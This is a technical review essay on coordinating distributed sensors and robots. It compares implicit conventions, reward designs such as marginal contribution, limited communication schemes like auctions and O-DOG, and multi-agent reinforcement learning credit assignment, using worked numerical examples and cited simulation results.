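Neely's sensors have to mix several rules because of the limits on their average power use. With K such limits, K + 1 rules are enough, so without any limits a single fixed rule is as good as any mixture. The 10-and-4 example has no such limits. Suppose that its two sensors run identical software, choose at the same moment and cannot see each other. If each picks the first target with probability p, the expected total is

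10 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 4 × (1 − p²) = 4 + 20p − 14p².

The expected value is largest when each sensor independently watches the first target with probability p = 5/7. It is then about 11.14, or 20% less than the manager's 14. The sensors watch different targets 41% of the time, both watch the first 51% of the time, and both watch the second 8%.

If each sensor chooses the first target with probability p, a sensor rewarded for its marginal contribution earns 10(1 − p) on average from the first target and 4p from the second. The two are equal at p = 5/7, so neither sensor gains by changing its probabilities, and the expected total is about 11.14. Equal sharing again puts both sensors on the first target, for a total of 10. The choice of reward therefore still matters, but it can recover only 1.14 of the 4 points lost when both sensors choose the first target.

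A line of code that gives each sensor its own target still obtains all 14. The sensors only need something that tells them apart, such as a serial number. A shared random number would not help, because two identical sensors reading the same number would still follow the same rule.

Such a convention is still implicit coordination, since the sensors exchange nothing before they act, but someone who knew about both sensors has already done part of the manager's work by making a joint plan and installing it. Neely's timetable also requires the sensors to keep their clocks synchronised so that they agree on the current slot. A supporter of the first view can fairly object that many networks allow this kind of preparation, and that comparing a manager with sensors that have agreed on nothing overstates the gap.

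A convention cannot use information that arrives later and reaches only one sensor. Suppose clouds hide the first target from each sensor half the time, independently, and neither sensor knows what the other can see. A manager would obtain 14 whenever at least one sensor could see the first target, and 4 otherwise, for an average of 11.5. If A takes the first target whenever it can and B always takes the second, the average is only 9. If both take the first whenever they can, the average is 10.5, because they duplicate work when both can see it. A timetable or shared random number cannot raise this average, because it would only mix rules that average 10.5 or less. The remaining 8.7% shortfall from the manager's average comes entirely from each sensor not knowing what the other can see.

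### Rewards for blind sensors

Blindness drastically weakens guarantees that cover every possible set of targets. A blind sensor can count only itself, so the number j in the reward v × f(j) is always 1. Whatever f the designer chose, the sensor compares the full values of its targets, as it would if it received full credit for each one.

*The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (Seaton and Brown, 2021) describes a network in which missing information does the most damage. Every sensor can watch a common target worth 1. Each of k blind sensors can also watch a private target, also worth 1, that no other sensor can reach. One further sensor sees everything but can watch only the common target. The best assignment sends every blind sensor to its private target, for a total of k + 1. But both targets look equally valuable to a blind sensor. If all the blind sensors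 choose the common target, no sensor gains by moving, and the total is 1. With ten blind sensors, the total can therefore fall to 1/11 of the optimum.

This example is the worst case. With k blind sensors among n, marginal contribution guarantees the larger of 1/(1 + k) and 1/n of the optimum in covering problems. The 1/n applies when every sensor is blind, and Gharesifard and Smith (2017) give a short proof of it in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*. Each sensor picks the option that is worth most on its own. The network's total is at least the stand-alone value of any one pick, which is at least the stand-alone value of that sensor's part in the optimal plan. The total is therefore at least the average of the n stand-alone values in the optimal plan. Because of diminishing returns, those values add up to at least the optimum, so their average is at least 1/n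 of it.

Until recently it was unclear whether another reward could do better. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, developed a method for calculating the best reward for any pattern of who can observe whom. The method groups sensors by which others they can observe and which others can observe them. It then sorts targets by how many sensors from each group watch them at the equilibrium, in the optimal plan, or in both. One linear program chooses target values that make the equilibrium as bad as possible, and a second finds the reward that minimises this worst-case loss. In covering problems with 15 sensors, marginal contribution matched the best possible reward as soon as one sensor was blind.

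Singh and Brown proved this in general in September 2026. With k blind sensors, no reward of the form v × f(j) guarantees more than the larger of 1/(1 + k) and 1/n, even if each sensor has its own f. Their cap of one half after a single lost connection follows from the network above with k = 1. Suppose B cannot observe A and can choose between a private target and a common one, both worth 1, while A can watch only the common one. B may choose the common target, which leaves the total at 1 out of a possible 2, and no reward can prevent this because B cannot see that A is there. The other sensors may see everything, but they cannot add to the total.

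The guarantee need not drop further when more connections fail. Singh and Brown show that marginal contribution still guarantees one half as long as at least one sensor in every pair can observe the other. Most of the loss in the guarantee comes from pairs in which neither sensor can observe the other.

Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, reached a similar conclusion for sensors that choose in a fixed order, each making the choice that adds most to those it has seen. In one of their examples, four agents choose among five targets. The optimum is 9, and agents that see all earlier choices obtain 8. If the second agent cannot see the first agent's choice and the fourth cannot see the third's, both duplicate earlier work and the total falls to 6. In general, the guaranteed fraction of the optimum falls roughly in inverse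 proportion to the size of the largest set of agents in which none observes another.

Grimsman and colleagues find that when a designer can use only a limited number of observation links, it is best to divide the agents into equal groups and let each agent see all earlier choices within its group. For 24 sensors in four groups of six, this takes 60 links instead of 276. The guarantee then lies between 1/5 and 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the full set of links.

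Missing information does less harm when the objective rewards some duplication. If j sensors on a target produce j^0.75 times as much as one sensor, fifteen sensors on one target produce 7.6 times as much as one, just over half of what they would produce if spread across fifteen equal targets. Singh and Brown calculate that for this objective the guarantee stays above one half even if all the sensors are blind. They also calculate that the best reward for full information remains close to the best possible when some or all of the sensors lose sight of the others, so the designer hardly needs to foresee which connections will fail.

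The result is stranger for supermodular objectives, which have increasing returns. For example, one camera that measures only direction gives a line towards the target, while two give its position. Singh and Brown show that if n sensors on one target produce w(n) times as much as one, no reward guarantees more than n/w(n), and full credit achieves this whatever the sensors can observe.

In one example, two sensors each have a private target worth 1 and share a common target worth 1 to a lone sensor but 4 to a pair (w(2) = 4). If each watches its private target, the total is 2 out of a possible 4. Neither gains by moving to the common target alone, because it would still earn 1. Neither the reward for a pair nor seeing the other sensor changes this choice. Missing information therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, because full information would not have improved it.

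Missing information can still lower the sensors' total value in practice. If the private targets are worth 1.01 each, full credit always leads each sensor to watch its own private target, for a total of 2.02. Sensors that can see each other and receive their marginal contributions have a second equilibrium, in which both watch the common target for a total of 4. A comparison of worst cases leaves out this advantage of information.

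These theorems support the second view only within two limits. They cover only equilibria in which no sensor randomises, and some patterns of observation produce games with no such equilibrium. They also cover only rewards of the form v × f(j), which excludes a scheme that rewarded A only for northern targets and B only for southern ones. Such a scheme would in effect use rewards to set a convention about which sensor covers which targets, and in some networks it could outperform any reward the theorems cover.

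### Why overlap matters more than blindness

A blind sensor does harm only if it duplicates somebody else's work. One measure of how much duplication is possible is the curvature of the objective,

c = 1 − min [W(S) − W(S without a)] / W(a),

where the minimum covers every set of actions S and every action a in it. The fraction compares what an action adds to the others with what it would be worth on its own. If c = 0, no action ever loses value because of the others. If c = 1, the others can make some action worthless, as happens when two perfect sensors watch the same target.

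*Communication- and Computation-Efficient Distributed Submodular Optimization in Robot Mesh Networks* (Xu, Garimella and Tzoumas, 2024) presents a method for robots that exchange messages with their neighbours, but its guarantee also covers robots with no neighbours. For robots that ignore one another, the guaranteed fraction of the optimum lies between 1 − c and 1/(1 + c), depending on how much their chosen actions overlap. This range is 80% to 83% for c = 0.2 and 50% to 67% for c = 0.5.

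The lower end is easy to derive. Each robot takes the action with the highest stand-alone value, so these values add up to at least the optimum. Each action keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of its stand-alone value when combined with the others, so the total is at least 1 − c times the optimum. If c = 1, this guarantee is zero, and Gharesifard and Smith's guarantee of 1/n is better.

Xu and colleagues leave open whether their bound is tight, but it is not tight when the chosen actions don't overlap. The total then equals the sum of the actions' stand-alone values, which is at least the optimum, so the robots lose nothing. In general, robots that ignore one another lose at most the value they count twice. In the 10-and-4 example, two sensors on the first target count its value of 10 twice and lose 4.

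This explains why widely spaced sensors can often manage without information about one another. Xu and colleagues give the example of drones with circular fields of view. A drone's view cannot overlap with any other if all the other drones are at least two viewing radii away. If the others may come as close as 1.8 radii, they can cover at most 36% of its view, however many there are. At 1.5 radii, they can cover at most 75%. Missing information therefore matters most in crowded scenes, where several sensors can reach the same few valuable targets.

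Another convention removes the overlap by giving each sensor its own sector. This works well if the targets are spread evenly, but it wastes sensors when the targets gather in one place. If both targets of the 10-and-4 example lie in A's sector, A watches the one worth 10 while B has nothing to do, and the network obtains only 10.

### How fragile the worst cases are

Seaton and Brown defend the reward-based approach against their own field's worst-case results. In the network with k blind sensors, each blind sensor is exactly indifferent between its private target and the common one. If the private targets were worth slightly more, all the blind sensors would choose them and the network would reach its optimum. If the values instead changed by small, independent random amounts, half of the blind sensors would on average prefer their private targets. With ten blind sensors, the expected result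 would rise from 9% to about 55% of the optimum.

They turn this observation into a theorem for problems in which each sensor watches one target. The values are scaled so that the best target is worth 1, and D is the smallest total increase in the targets' values that would make an optimal assignment an equilibrium. With k blind sensors, the network achieves at least the smaller of one half and 1/(1 + k − D) of the optimum. A problem with a very poor equilibrium must therefore have a small D, so a small increase in its targets' values would make an optimal assignment an equilibrium.

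However, "close" can cover quite large differences. Suppose ten sensors are blind and each private target is worth 0.5, half as much as the common one. D is then 5. All the blind sensors strictly prefer the common target, and the network obtains 1 out of a possible 6, or 17%. Small changes in the values would not alter this. The situation requires only one target that everyone can reach and that is clearly more valuable than the rest, so it is not contrived. The theorem shows that the very lowest guarantees depend on near-ties, but results below 20% can occur without them.

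To test whether noise in the sensors' choices helps, Seaton and Brown also simulated a network with D = 1 in which the sensors used log-linear learning. Every sensor could also choose among three worthless targets, so that too much noise would do harm. At low temperatures, the network averaged 9% of the optimum over 200,000 steps. At the best temperature it averaged 46%, and at higher temperatures it did worse again. The improvement follows from the log-linear formula, under which a blind sensor at the best temperature watches its private target about 40% of the time, simply because that target is nearly as valuable as the common one.

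This is a large improvement for a method that needs no messages, and Seaton and Brown found that noise gave the largest relative gains in the networks with the poorest guarantees. But the network still loses more than half of the available value, and the best temperature depends on the targets' values, which the designer may not know. A rule that sent each blind sensor to its private target would obtain all of the value, but someone would have to know in advance which targets only one sensor could reach.

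The 10-and-4 example shows the same limit. Two blind sensors using log-linear learning obtain about 10 at low temperatures, because both nearly always choose the first target. At a temperature of about 6.5, each chooses it with probability 5/7 and the average rises to 11.14. Higher temperatures bring the average down towards 10.5. Tuning the temperature can therefore match the best common rule, but the average still falls 2.86 short of the maximum of 14, because neither sensor can tell which target the other has chosen.

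## The view that limited communication is worth more than a better reward

In 2006 Simon Haykin, who first proposed networks of radars that learn from their surroundings, described two ways to run them. Either a coordinator makes every decision, or each radar decides alone and a fusion centre only combines the measurements. Howard and Buehrer (2022), in *Decentralized Bandits with Feedback for Cognitive Radar Networks*, object that the coordinator can fail and needs many messages, while radars that learn alone may still be learning when the target leaves. Researchers who hold the third view think a few well-chosen messages can avoid most of both problems.

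In the earlier example with clouds, each sensor can see the target worth 10 only half the time, and no convention averages more than 10.5. If A sends B one bit to indicate whether it is watching that target, the network can average 11.5, the same as the manager. When A can see the target worth 10, A watches it and B takes the second target. When A can't, A takes the second target and B tries the first. Neely's two reporting sensors also reach their manager's 0.5 if sensor 1 announces each report before sensor 2 decides.

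### Announcing choices to neighbours

In the simplest method, which Grimsman and colleagues studied, sensors choose in a fixed order, and each picks the option that adds the most value given the choices announced so far. If every sensor hears all the earlier choices, the method guarantees at least half of the optimal value, under the same conditions as Vetta's result for marginal contribution.

The two guarantees match because each sensor maximises its marginal contribution in both cases. Messages and rewards are not really alternatives here, because a sensor needs the announcements to calculate that contribution. Without them, it is a blind sensor and in effect receives full credit.

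The disadvantage of choosing in sequence is that sensors have to wait for one another. In a team of 20, the last sensor has to receive 19 earlier choices before it can act. *Distributed Online Submodular Maximization under Communication Delays* (Xu and Tzoumas, 2026) discusses a sequential method for environments that the agents cannot predict. In the worst case, the time this method needs to reach good choices grows with the fifth power of the number of agents, so doubling the team could multiply that time by 32.

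In their alternative, all agents choose at once and learn from messages that arrive later. Each agent keeps a weight for every action and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. It then sends its choice to its neighbours, which can relay it to others. When the others' choices for that moment have arrived, the agent calculates what its own action added to them and adjusts that action's weight. Relaying messages to more distant agents improves the guarantee, because each agent can take account of more of the others. But it slows learning, because the agent waits longer to find out how well each choice worked.

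### How many neighbours a robot needs

Sharma, Navsalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Distributed Submodular Coordination with Applications to Multi-Target Tracking with Multiple Robots*, added forecasts to this method and called the result O-DOG. They simulated 20 robots following 16 targets and 50 robots following 40, with about the same density of robots in both cases. A quarter of the targets fled when a robot came within 20 m. In each round, an O-DOG robot does the following:

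1. It predicts where the targets will go and what its neighbours will do.
2. It draws one of 31 combinations of speed and turn, favouring those that have worked well and that the forecast supports.
3. It moves, and exchanges choices with its k nearest teammates in a single step.
4. It calculates what each of the 31 commands would have added to its neighbours' choices, and updates its weights.

Sharma and colleagues compared O-DOG with a sequential method called OSG and with a version of OSG that uses the same forecasts as O-DOG. The radio link carried 0.25 megabits per second, and each hop took 50 milliseconds. The table gives the average distance from a target to the nearest robot, so lower numbers are better.

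| Method | 20 robots | 50 robots |
|---|---|---|
| O-DOG, no neighbours | more than 63.5 m | more than 59.9 m |
| Sequential (OSG) | 63.5 m | 59.9 m |
| O-DOG, one neighbour | less than 63.5 m | about 60 m |
| Sequential with forecasts | 30.9 m | 43.4 m |
| O-DOG, five neighbours | 22.5 m | 26.3 m |
| O-DOG, ten neighbours | 16.6 m | 19.1 m |

The robots with no neighbours had forecasts and chose new actions more than twice as often as the OSG robots, which had no forecasts. They still did worse, so forecasts and faster decisions did not make up for ignoring one another. With one neighbour each, the robots beat OSG in teams of 20 and roughly matched it in teams of 50. O-DOG needed more neighbours to beat the sequential method that used forecasts, but with five it won from every starting position.

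Communicating with more than about ten neighbours brought only marginal gains. In this simulation, a robot contributes to a target only when it is within 150 m, and an evenly spread team of either size would have about five robots that close to a target. Information from robots much further away rarely changes what a robot should do.

Sharma and colleagues point out that O-DOG with five neighbours sends about half as many messages per round as the sequential method in the smaller team (100 instead of 190). But it completes four rounds in the time the sequential method takes for one, so it sends about twice as many messages per second. That could matter a lot to a battery-powered sensor. The comparison also doesn't show how communication compares with a better reward, because every version used marginal contribution, calculated from whatever choices the robot knew. It does show that this reward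 performs poorly when a robot knows nothing about its teammates.

### Choosing whom to listen to

If a sensor can listen to only a few others, the nearest ones are not always the most useful. A camera may stand next to another that faces the opposite way, while a more distant one covers the same ground. Bhargav, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Equilibrium-Seeking in Target Coverage Games via Self-Configurable Networks under Limited Communication*, let each sensor learn whom to listen to. They measure the "value of coordination" of a set of neighbours as

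W(a_i) − [W(a_i and the neighbours' actions) − W(the neighbours' actions)],

where a_i is the sensor's own action. This is the value that the sensor would wrongly claim if it ignored those neighbours. If both sensors in the 10-and-4 example watch the first target, A's value of coordination with B is 10 − 0 = 10. With a third sensor that watches something else, it is zero.

In each round, a sensor picks a direction to face, then draws up to three neighbours at random according to their weights. It asks what each neighbour is covering and raises the weight of those that reveal the most overlap. In the simulation, an attacker also learned from round to round and moved the targets to where the sensors covered them least. Sensors that chose their own neighbours covered more than those that listened to the nearest or to random neighbours, and about as much as those that could listen to every sensor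 in range.

The learning ran for 10,000 rounds, which would take 50 minutes at O-DOG's pace of one round every 0.3 seconds. That may be acceptable for fixed cameras but not for drones chasing a vehicle. The theory also guarantees nothing when one sensor can make another completely redundant, as in the 10-and-4 example, so the evidence for such cases comes from the simulations.

### Bidding for targets

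Auctions let sensors compare their claims without a fixed order. The best-known method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which each sensor both bids and keeps track of the bidding:

1. A sensor calculates how much each target would add to those it already has. It bids that amount on targets where it can beat the highest bid it knows of.
2. It sends its neighbours a list of the highest bids, who made them and how recent the information is.
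3. A sensor that learns of a higher bid gives up the target, and a fixed rule settles ties.
4. The sensors repeat these steps until no one's list changes.

In the 10-and-4 example, both sensors bid 10 for the first target. If A wins the tie, B takes the second target and the network obtains 14. The auction can still fail in the example with three targets, just as a manager that assigns the sensors in turn can. Both sensors again bid 10 for the most valuable target, and if A wins the tie, the total is 11 instead of 14. This happens because the bids reflect what a target is worth to each sensor, but not what each would lose by taking its next-best option. With diminishing returns, the auction guarantees at least half of the optimum.

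*Tracking mulitple targets with multiple radars using Distributed Auctions* (Larrenie, Buron and Barbaresco, 2023) adapts this method to radars. A first auction gives each target a main radar, and a second uses any spare capacity to give some targets another. Two radars can locate a target more precisely than one because their areas of uncertainty overlap only partly. The paper compares the auctions with a central solver in five kinds of scenario, with three to eight radars and ten to thirty targets.

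When the radars had capacity to spare, the auctions did about as well as the solver or better, and used less radar time. The solver recalculated the allocation at every step without looking ahead, so targets often passed from one radar to another and the tracking filters lost some of what they had built up. The auctions changed an allocation only when a radar had spare capacity. Their advantage is therefore over a central manager that does not plan ahead. When many radars were all fully loaded, the solver searched the combinations more thoroughly than the auctions and left fewer targets untracked.

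The auctions restart at every time step, before they can settle. If a target between two radars is becoming more threatening, each radar compares its current bid with the other's old, lower one, and both track the target. If the threat is falling, each may compare its bid with the other's old, higher one, and then neither tracks the target.

### Half the observations, nearly the same score

*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* simulates a much larger auction, with 108 satellites in low orbit. The satellites form teams, each with a commander that bids for targets. The commander draws up one rough schedule with the target and one without it, then bids the difference in their scores. The target goes to the highest bidder's team, and other teams do not schedule observations of it. After about 57 rounds of bidding, no two commanders still claimed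 the same target.

The central scheduler achieved roughly 50% of the greatest possible number of observations and the auction roughly 25%, yet the auction's score stayed within 1% of the central scheduler's. The scores can be this close because repeated observations of a target add less and less to the score, and the satellites outnumbered the visible targets by at least 1.7 to 1. Nearly every target had at least one observer under both methods, so the auction mostly lost repeat observations of targets it already covered. If a first observation scored 1 and a second added only 0.01, going from two observations per target to one would lower the score by about 1%.

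But those extra observations mattered for tracking, because each satellite measures only a target's direction and it takes two satellites to fix the target's position. With central scheduling and decentralised processing of the measurements, the system tracked an average of 34.7% of targets to within 5 km of their true positions over the simulation. With the auction, the average was 19.2%, which is 45% lower. The score gave little weight to the second observation, although this was often the one that made a track possible.

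This is a problem for the third view. The commanders had lossless links and exchanged bids until their conflicts disappeared, but the score was within 1% of the central result throughout, even in the early rounds when they still disagreed. The score is therefore little evidence of what the messages were worth. A score that rewarded pairs of observations, combined with a rule that let teams share targets, might well have helped more than further bidding.

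### Occasional feedback from a centre

The hybrid radar network of Howard and Buehrer keeps a coordinator but has it send very little. Five radars track an aircraft, and each must choose one of eight radio channels. Some channels have more interference than others, and two radars on the same channel disrupt each other. The network learns in stages:

1. The coordinator sends a list of channel assignments to try, none of which puts two radars on the same channel.
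2. The radars work through the list together, measure the signal quality and report back.
3. The coordinator removes the assignments that are clearly worse and sends a shorter list.
4. Once the network has settled, the coordinator sends only the aircraft's estimated position and velocity. Each radar then works out the best assignment for the whole network and takes its own part in it.

The last step works because the radars make the same calculation from the same information, so they can avoid one another without announcing their choices. It assumes that all radars rank the channels in the same order, even if signal quality differs from one radar to another.

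The coordinator sent each radar fewer than two values per interval on average. A version that kept sending every radar's results for every channel sent more than 30 and tracked the aircraft only slightly better. Both settled after about 100 intervals, whereas radars that learned without any feedback could need 2,500. An interval lasts about 0.05 seconds, so these periods are about five seconds and two minutes. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second would cover 1 km in the shorter period and more than 25 km in the longer one, which would take it well outside the 10 km square containing the radars.

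Two other versions help explain where the improvement came from. In one, the radars followed a random sequence of assignments fixed in advance. They never interfered with one another, but they tracked far less accurately than the learning versions with feedback, because a fixed sequence cannot favour the better channels. In the other, the coordinator helped only during the learning stages, after which each radar relied on its own estimate of the aircraft's position. This version tracked less accurately than the hybrid but much better than the random sequence, so most of the benefit came from the early messages.

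The figure of two values covers only messages from the coordinator to the radars. The radars also send it their measurements of the aircraft in every interval, so the network needs working links in both directions. Howard and Buehrer acknowledge that the radars come to rely on the coordinator. If it failed after the learning stages, the radars could probably continue with somewhat poorer tracking, but if it failed earlier, they would have no common list of assignments to work through.

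### Lost messages, private plans and delay

Critics of this view can point out that links are least reliable where independent sensors are most useful, for example under jamming. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested six methods for dividing ten places to visit among four robots, simulating messages lost at random, in bursts and over long distances. When five of the methods had to agree on a complete plan before the robots moved, three that exchange bids or routes sometimes failed to settle on one as the links got worse.

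A method that sends no bids settled in every condition. Each robot solves the same assignment problem for the whole team and carries out its own part, much as Howard and Buehrer's radars do. In missions with poor links, its longest route averaged 24.78 steps, close to the best method's 24.49, and it sent the fewest messages per step travelled. This favours implicit coordination, but only for robots that hold nearly the same information. In the planning test, every robot knew all the starting positions and destinations from the start, so lost messages could not affect this method. The only other method that always settled combines messages with predictions of what the other robots will do.

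Lost messages do more damage when robots claim many tasks in advance. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) reports that, under one auction method, packet loss increased the team's total travel by 19.7% when each robot claimed one task at a time and by 64.7% when each could claim up to twelve. A limit of twelve gave the least travel with perfect links, but a limit of two was best with packet loss. One likely reason is that a robot outbid on one task also gives up every later task on its list, so a single late message can undo a long plan.

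Some owners may refuse to exchange such messages. The radars of Larrenie and colleagues send each other their areas of uncertainty along with their bids, which would show an ally how precisely each radar can locate each target. O-DOG robots send their most likely next moves. A navy or a satellite company might consider either kind of message too revealing, even if the network would gain a lot from it. The auctions also assume that every bid is honest.

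Even with willing owners and working links, messages take time. Xu and colleagues mention a method with the best possible guarantee of 63% that may need tens of minutes to coordinate ten simulated robots, even without communication delays. In the tracking study, the length of a sequential round with N robots is

N × 0.5 ms + (N − 1) × 50 ms + transmission time,

where the first term is computing and the second is the delay of each hand-over. This gives 1.1 seconds for 20 robots and 3.3 seconds for 50. O-DOG's single exchange with ten neighbours takes 0.06 seconds, whatever the size of the team.

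As a result, robots that know more about their team can track worse. In the sequential method, a robot knows on average the choices of 9.5 others in a team of 20 and 24.5 others in a team of 50. The version with forecasts kept the nearest robot 30.9 m from a target in the smaller team but 43.4 m in the larger one. The larger team could choose new actions only every 3.4 seconds, and a fleeing target covers 41 m in that time. O-DOG robots that knew the choices of five neighbours stayed within 26.3 m of a target on average.

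A faster radio link gives a cleaner measure of the effect of delay, because the robots, the method and the messages stay the same. With it, the team of 50 chose every 2.5 seconds instead of every 3.4, and the average distance fell from 43.4 m to 38.3 m. The sequential method had another weakness besides delay, because robots early in the sequence had to choose without knowing what the later ones would do. Even when Sharma and colleagues removed the communication limits and let the sequential method choose every half second, O-DOG with ten or more neighbours tracked up to 34% closer.

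## Whether learning agents can find the cooperative solution from their rewards

Most of the sensors discussed so far could calculate the value of each option. A reinforcement learning agent starts without this knowledge. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that brought high rewards. Even when the reward function has a good equilibrium, agents can learn poorly from it, because each agent's reward also depends on what all the others did. Working out each agent's contribution to a joint result is called the credit assignment problem.

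### How the rest of the team hides one sensor's effect

Suppose the two sensors in the 10-and-4 example know nothing about the targets and begin by choosing at random. Sensor A tries each target several times and compares its average rewards. With full credit, A always receives 10 for the first target and 4 for the second, so one trial of each is enough to learn which gives the higher reward. B learns this just as quickly. Because this individual reward is misaligned with the network's total, both sensors settle on the first target, and the network obtains 10 instead of 14.

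The shared reward is aligned but noisy. While B chooses at random, W averages 12 when A watches the first target (10 or 14, depending on B) and 9 when A watches the second (14 or 4). The first target is better for A by 3 on average, but the reward from either target varies by more than that between trials. A needs about 13 trials of each target before the gap of 3 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

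The difference reward, the learning literature's term for marginal contribution, has the same equilibria as the shared reward. It gives A either 0 or 10 for the first target and either 4 or 0 for the second. The averages, 5 and 2, again differ by 3. With only two sensors, the difference reward is no less noisy than the shared reward, and A still needs 13 trials of each target.

The advantage appears when more sensors join. Suppose that the others work on targets that A and B cannot reach, and that each adds either 0 or 10 to W at random. Each of them adds 25 to the variance of A's shared reward. None of them affects A's difference reward, because they add the same amount to W whether or not A is there. With n sensors, the number of trials that A needs of each target under the shared reward is

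4/9 × [29 + 50(n − 2)],

where 29 is the variance that B causes, summed over A's two options.

| Sensors | Trials of each target, shared reward | Trials of each target, difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 20 | 413 | 13 |
| 100 | 2,191 | 13 |

With enough trials, agents can still learn the right answer from the shared reward. Agents that train for millions of rounds in a simulator may be able to run the extra trials, but sensors that have to learn during a mission usually can't. The table also assumes that B keeps choosing at random. In practice B is learning too, so each sensor is learning about a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. Once B watches the first target more than 5/7 of the time, the second target becomes the better choice for A.

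Recent proofs support the idea that the difference reward reduces noise without changing what the agents learn. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which concerns teams of language models, describes such rewards as removing the variation that teammates cause while preserving the team's policy gradient. This is the direction in which small changes to the agents' behaviour raise the expected team result fastest. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats the shared reward as a special case in which the designer subtracts zero, and gives a condition under which subtracting a counterfactual lowers the variance. The condition is needed because a badly chosen counterfactual can add noise.

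Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation*, analyse objectives with diminishing returns. They prove that when an agent becomes slightly more likely to choose an action, the expected value of W changes at a rate equal to that action's average marginal contribution. Each difference reward is therefore an unbiased sample of the direction in which the agent should adjust. Liu and colleagues also prove that a variant that adjusts the action probabilities directly achieves at least half of the optimum on average, minus an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of learning steps. Vetta's theorem guarantees the same fraction, so learning from samples need not lower the guarantee. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks used in their larger experiments.

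### Drones that learned from different rewards

Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compared the shared and difference rewards. In their simulation, two rogue drones enter a 50 m square from opposite edges and fly straight towards points near its centre. The defending drones start in the middle, and each can detect an intruder within 5 m. At each of 30 steps, a defender stays put or moves 1 or 3 m in one of four directions.

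The shared reward, G, is the number of intruders that the team detects at that step, counting each intruder once. Defender j's difference reward is

D_j = G − G_(−j),

where G_(−j) is the number that the team would have detected if defender j had detected nothing. Suppose that defenders 1 and 2 both follow the first intruder while defender 3 follows the second. Under the shared reward, all three receive 2. Under the difference reward, defender 3 receives 1 and the other two receive 0, which gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

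Each defender learned its own action values over 100,000 simulated episodes, and Valianti and colleagues repeated the training 20 times. The table shows the average total of G per episode.

| Defenders | Shared reward | Difference reward | Optimum with known flight paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.28 (64.88%) | 33.96 (72.77%) | 46.67 |
| 4 | 37.55 (80.49%) | 44.20 (94.75%) | 46.65 |

The percentages are fractions of the optimum in the last column, so 94.75% is 44.20 divided by 46.65. To calculate this optimum, Valianti and colleagues had to assume that the intruders' entire flight paths were known in advance. No real manager could match that optimum, so a shortfall of only 5.25% is strong evidence that the four defenders cooperated well. The difference reward's lead over the shared reward grew from 12% with two defenders to 18% with four. This fits the noise calculation, although two team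 sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The two-defender team fell 27% short of the optimum even with the difference reward. The optimum is almost the same for both team sizes, because two defenders that know the flight paths can follow one intruder each. Defenders that don't know the paths have to search, and two can see at most 6% of the square at once, while four can see about 13%. Much of the shortfall is therefore probably because the defenders didn't know where the intruders were, which no reward could change. A central controller with the same limited view would have shown how much of the shortfall this explains, but the study did not include one. Each defender did know how many teammates lay in each of four directions and how far away they were on average.

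Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, tested larger teams. Their drones leave a base, carry out tasks such as inspecting wind turbines, and must return before their batteries run out. With up to 10 drones on a 5 × 5 grid, shared and individual rewards led to similar success rates. As Li and Li enlarged the grid in steps to 8 × 8 and the team to 26 drones, the success rate fell sharply with the shared reward but stayed close to 100% with the individual reward.

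The individual reward was close to a difference reward, so this result does not mean that self-interest works better than a common goal. The simulator processed the drones one at a time and rewarded each for the reduction in the team's remaining work that its own action caused. Two drones could therefore never receive credit for the same work, which can happen under full credit. The study supports rewards that give clear credit, but it does not show that misaligned rewards are harmless. Each drone also knew the position, latest action and battery level of every other drone, which would require a lot of communication in the field.

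Another remedy for a noisy shared reward is to add a penalty by hand. In *Distributed Wildfire Surveillance with Autonomous Aircraft using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2018) trained aircraft to follow the edge of a spreading fire. In one version, the aircraft shared a map, and each was rewarded whenever any of them discovered a new burning patch. Two aircraft spread out well, but four flew in two pairs until Julian and Kochenderfer added a small penalty for flying close together. The shared reward may not have been the only cause of the pairing, because the controller computed scores for one other aircraft at a time and added them up.

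A penalty like this assumes what good teamwork looks like. Another version of the controller used such a penalty from the start. When the fire formed an arc instead of a ring, its aircraft tended to stay at opposite ends and only occasionally flew along the fire front. This version scored 4.5% lower than the one with the common map, but the difference was within the margin of error. A difference reward needs no such assumption, because it penalises closeness only when two aircraft see the same thing.

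### Points that need several rovers at once

In all these tasks, one sensor can earn a target's value alone. Some measurements need several sensors at the same time, and researchers often study this problem with simulated planetary rovers. In a common version, described in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020), a point of interest counts only when a minimum number of rovers, set by the coupling factor, are close to it at once. The rewards below are for a point worth 10 and a coupling factor of three.

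| Rovers at the point | W | Difference reward of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

The first two rovers to arrive receive nothing, because removing either of them would not change W. If no rover is near the point, none gains by going there alone, so all of them staying away is an equilibrium with a total of zero. Vetta's guarantee of one half requires diminishing returns, so it does not apply when the third rover adds more than the first. The shared reward is no better, because it is also zero until the third rover arrives.

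Rovers that explore at random will rarely find the reward if a point needs several of them at once. Suppose that each of six rovers is at the point 10% of the time, independently of the others. A rover there receives a difference reward only if the number of rovers at the point, including itself, is exactly the number needed. This happens on 59% of its visits if the point needs one rover, 7.3% if it needs three, and 0.045%, or about one visit in 2,200, if it needs five.

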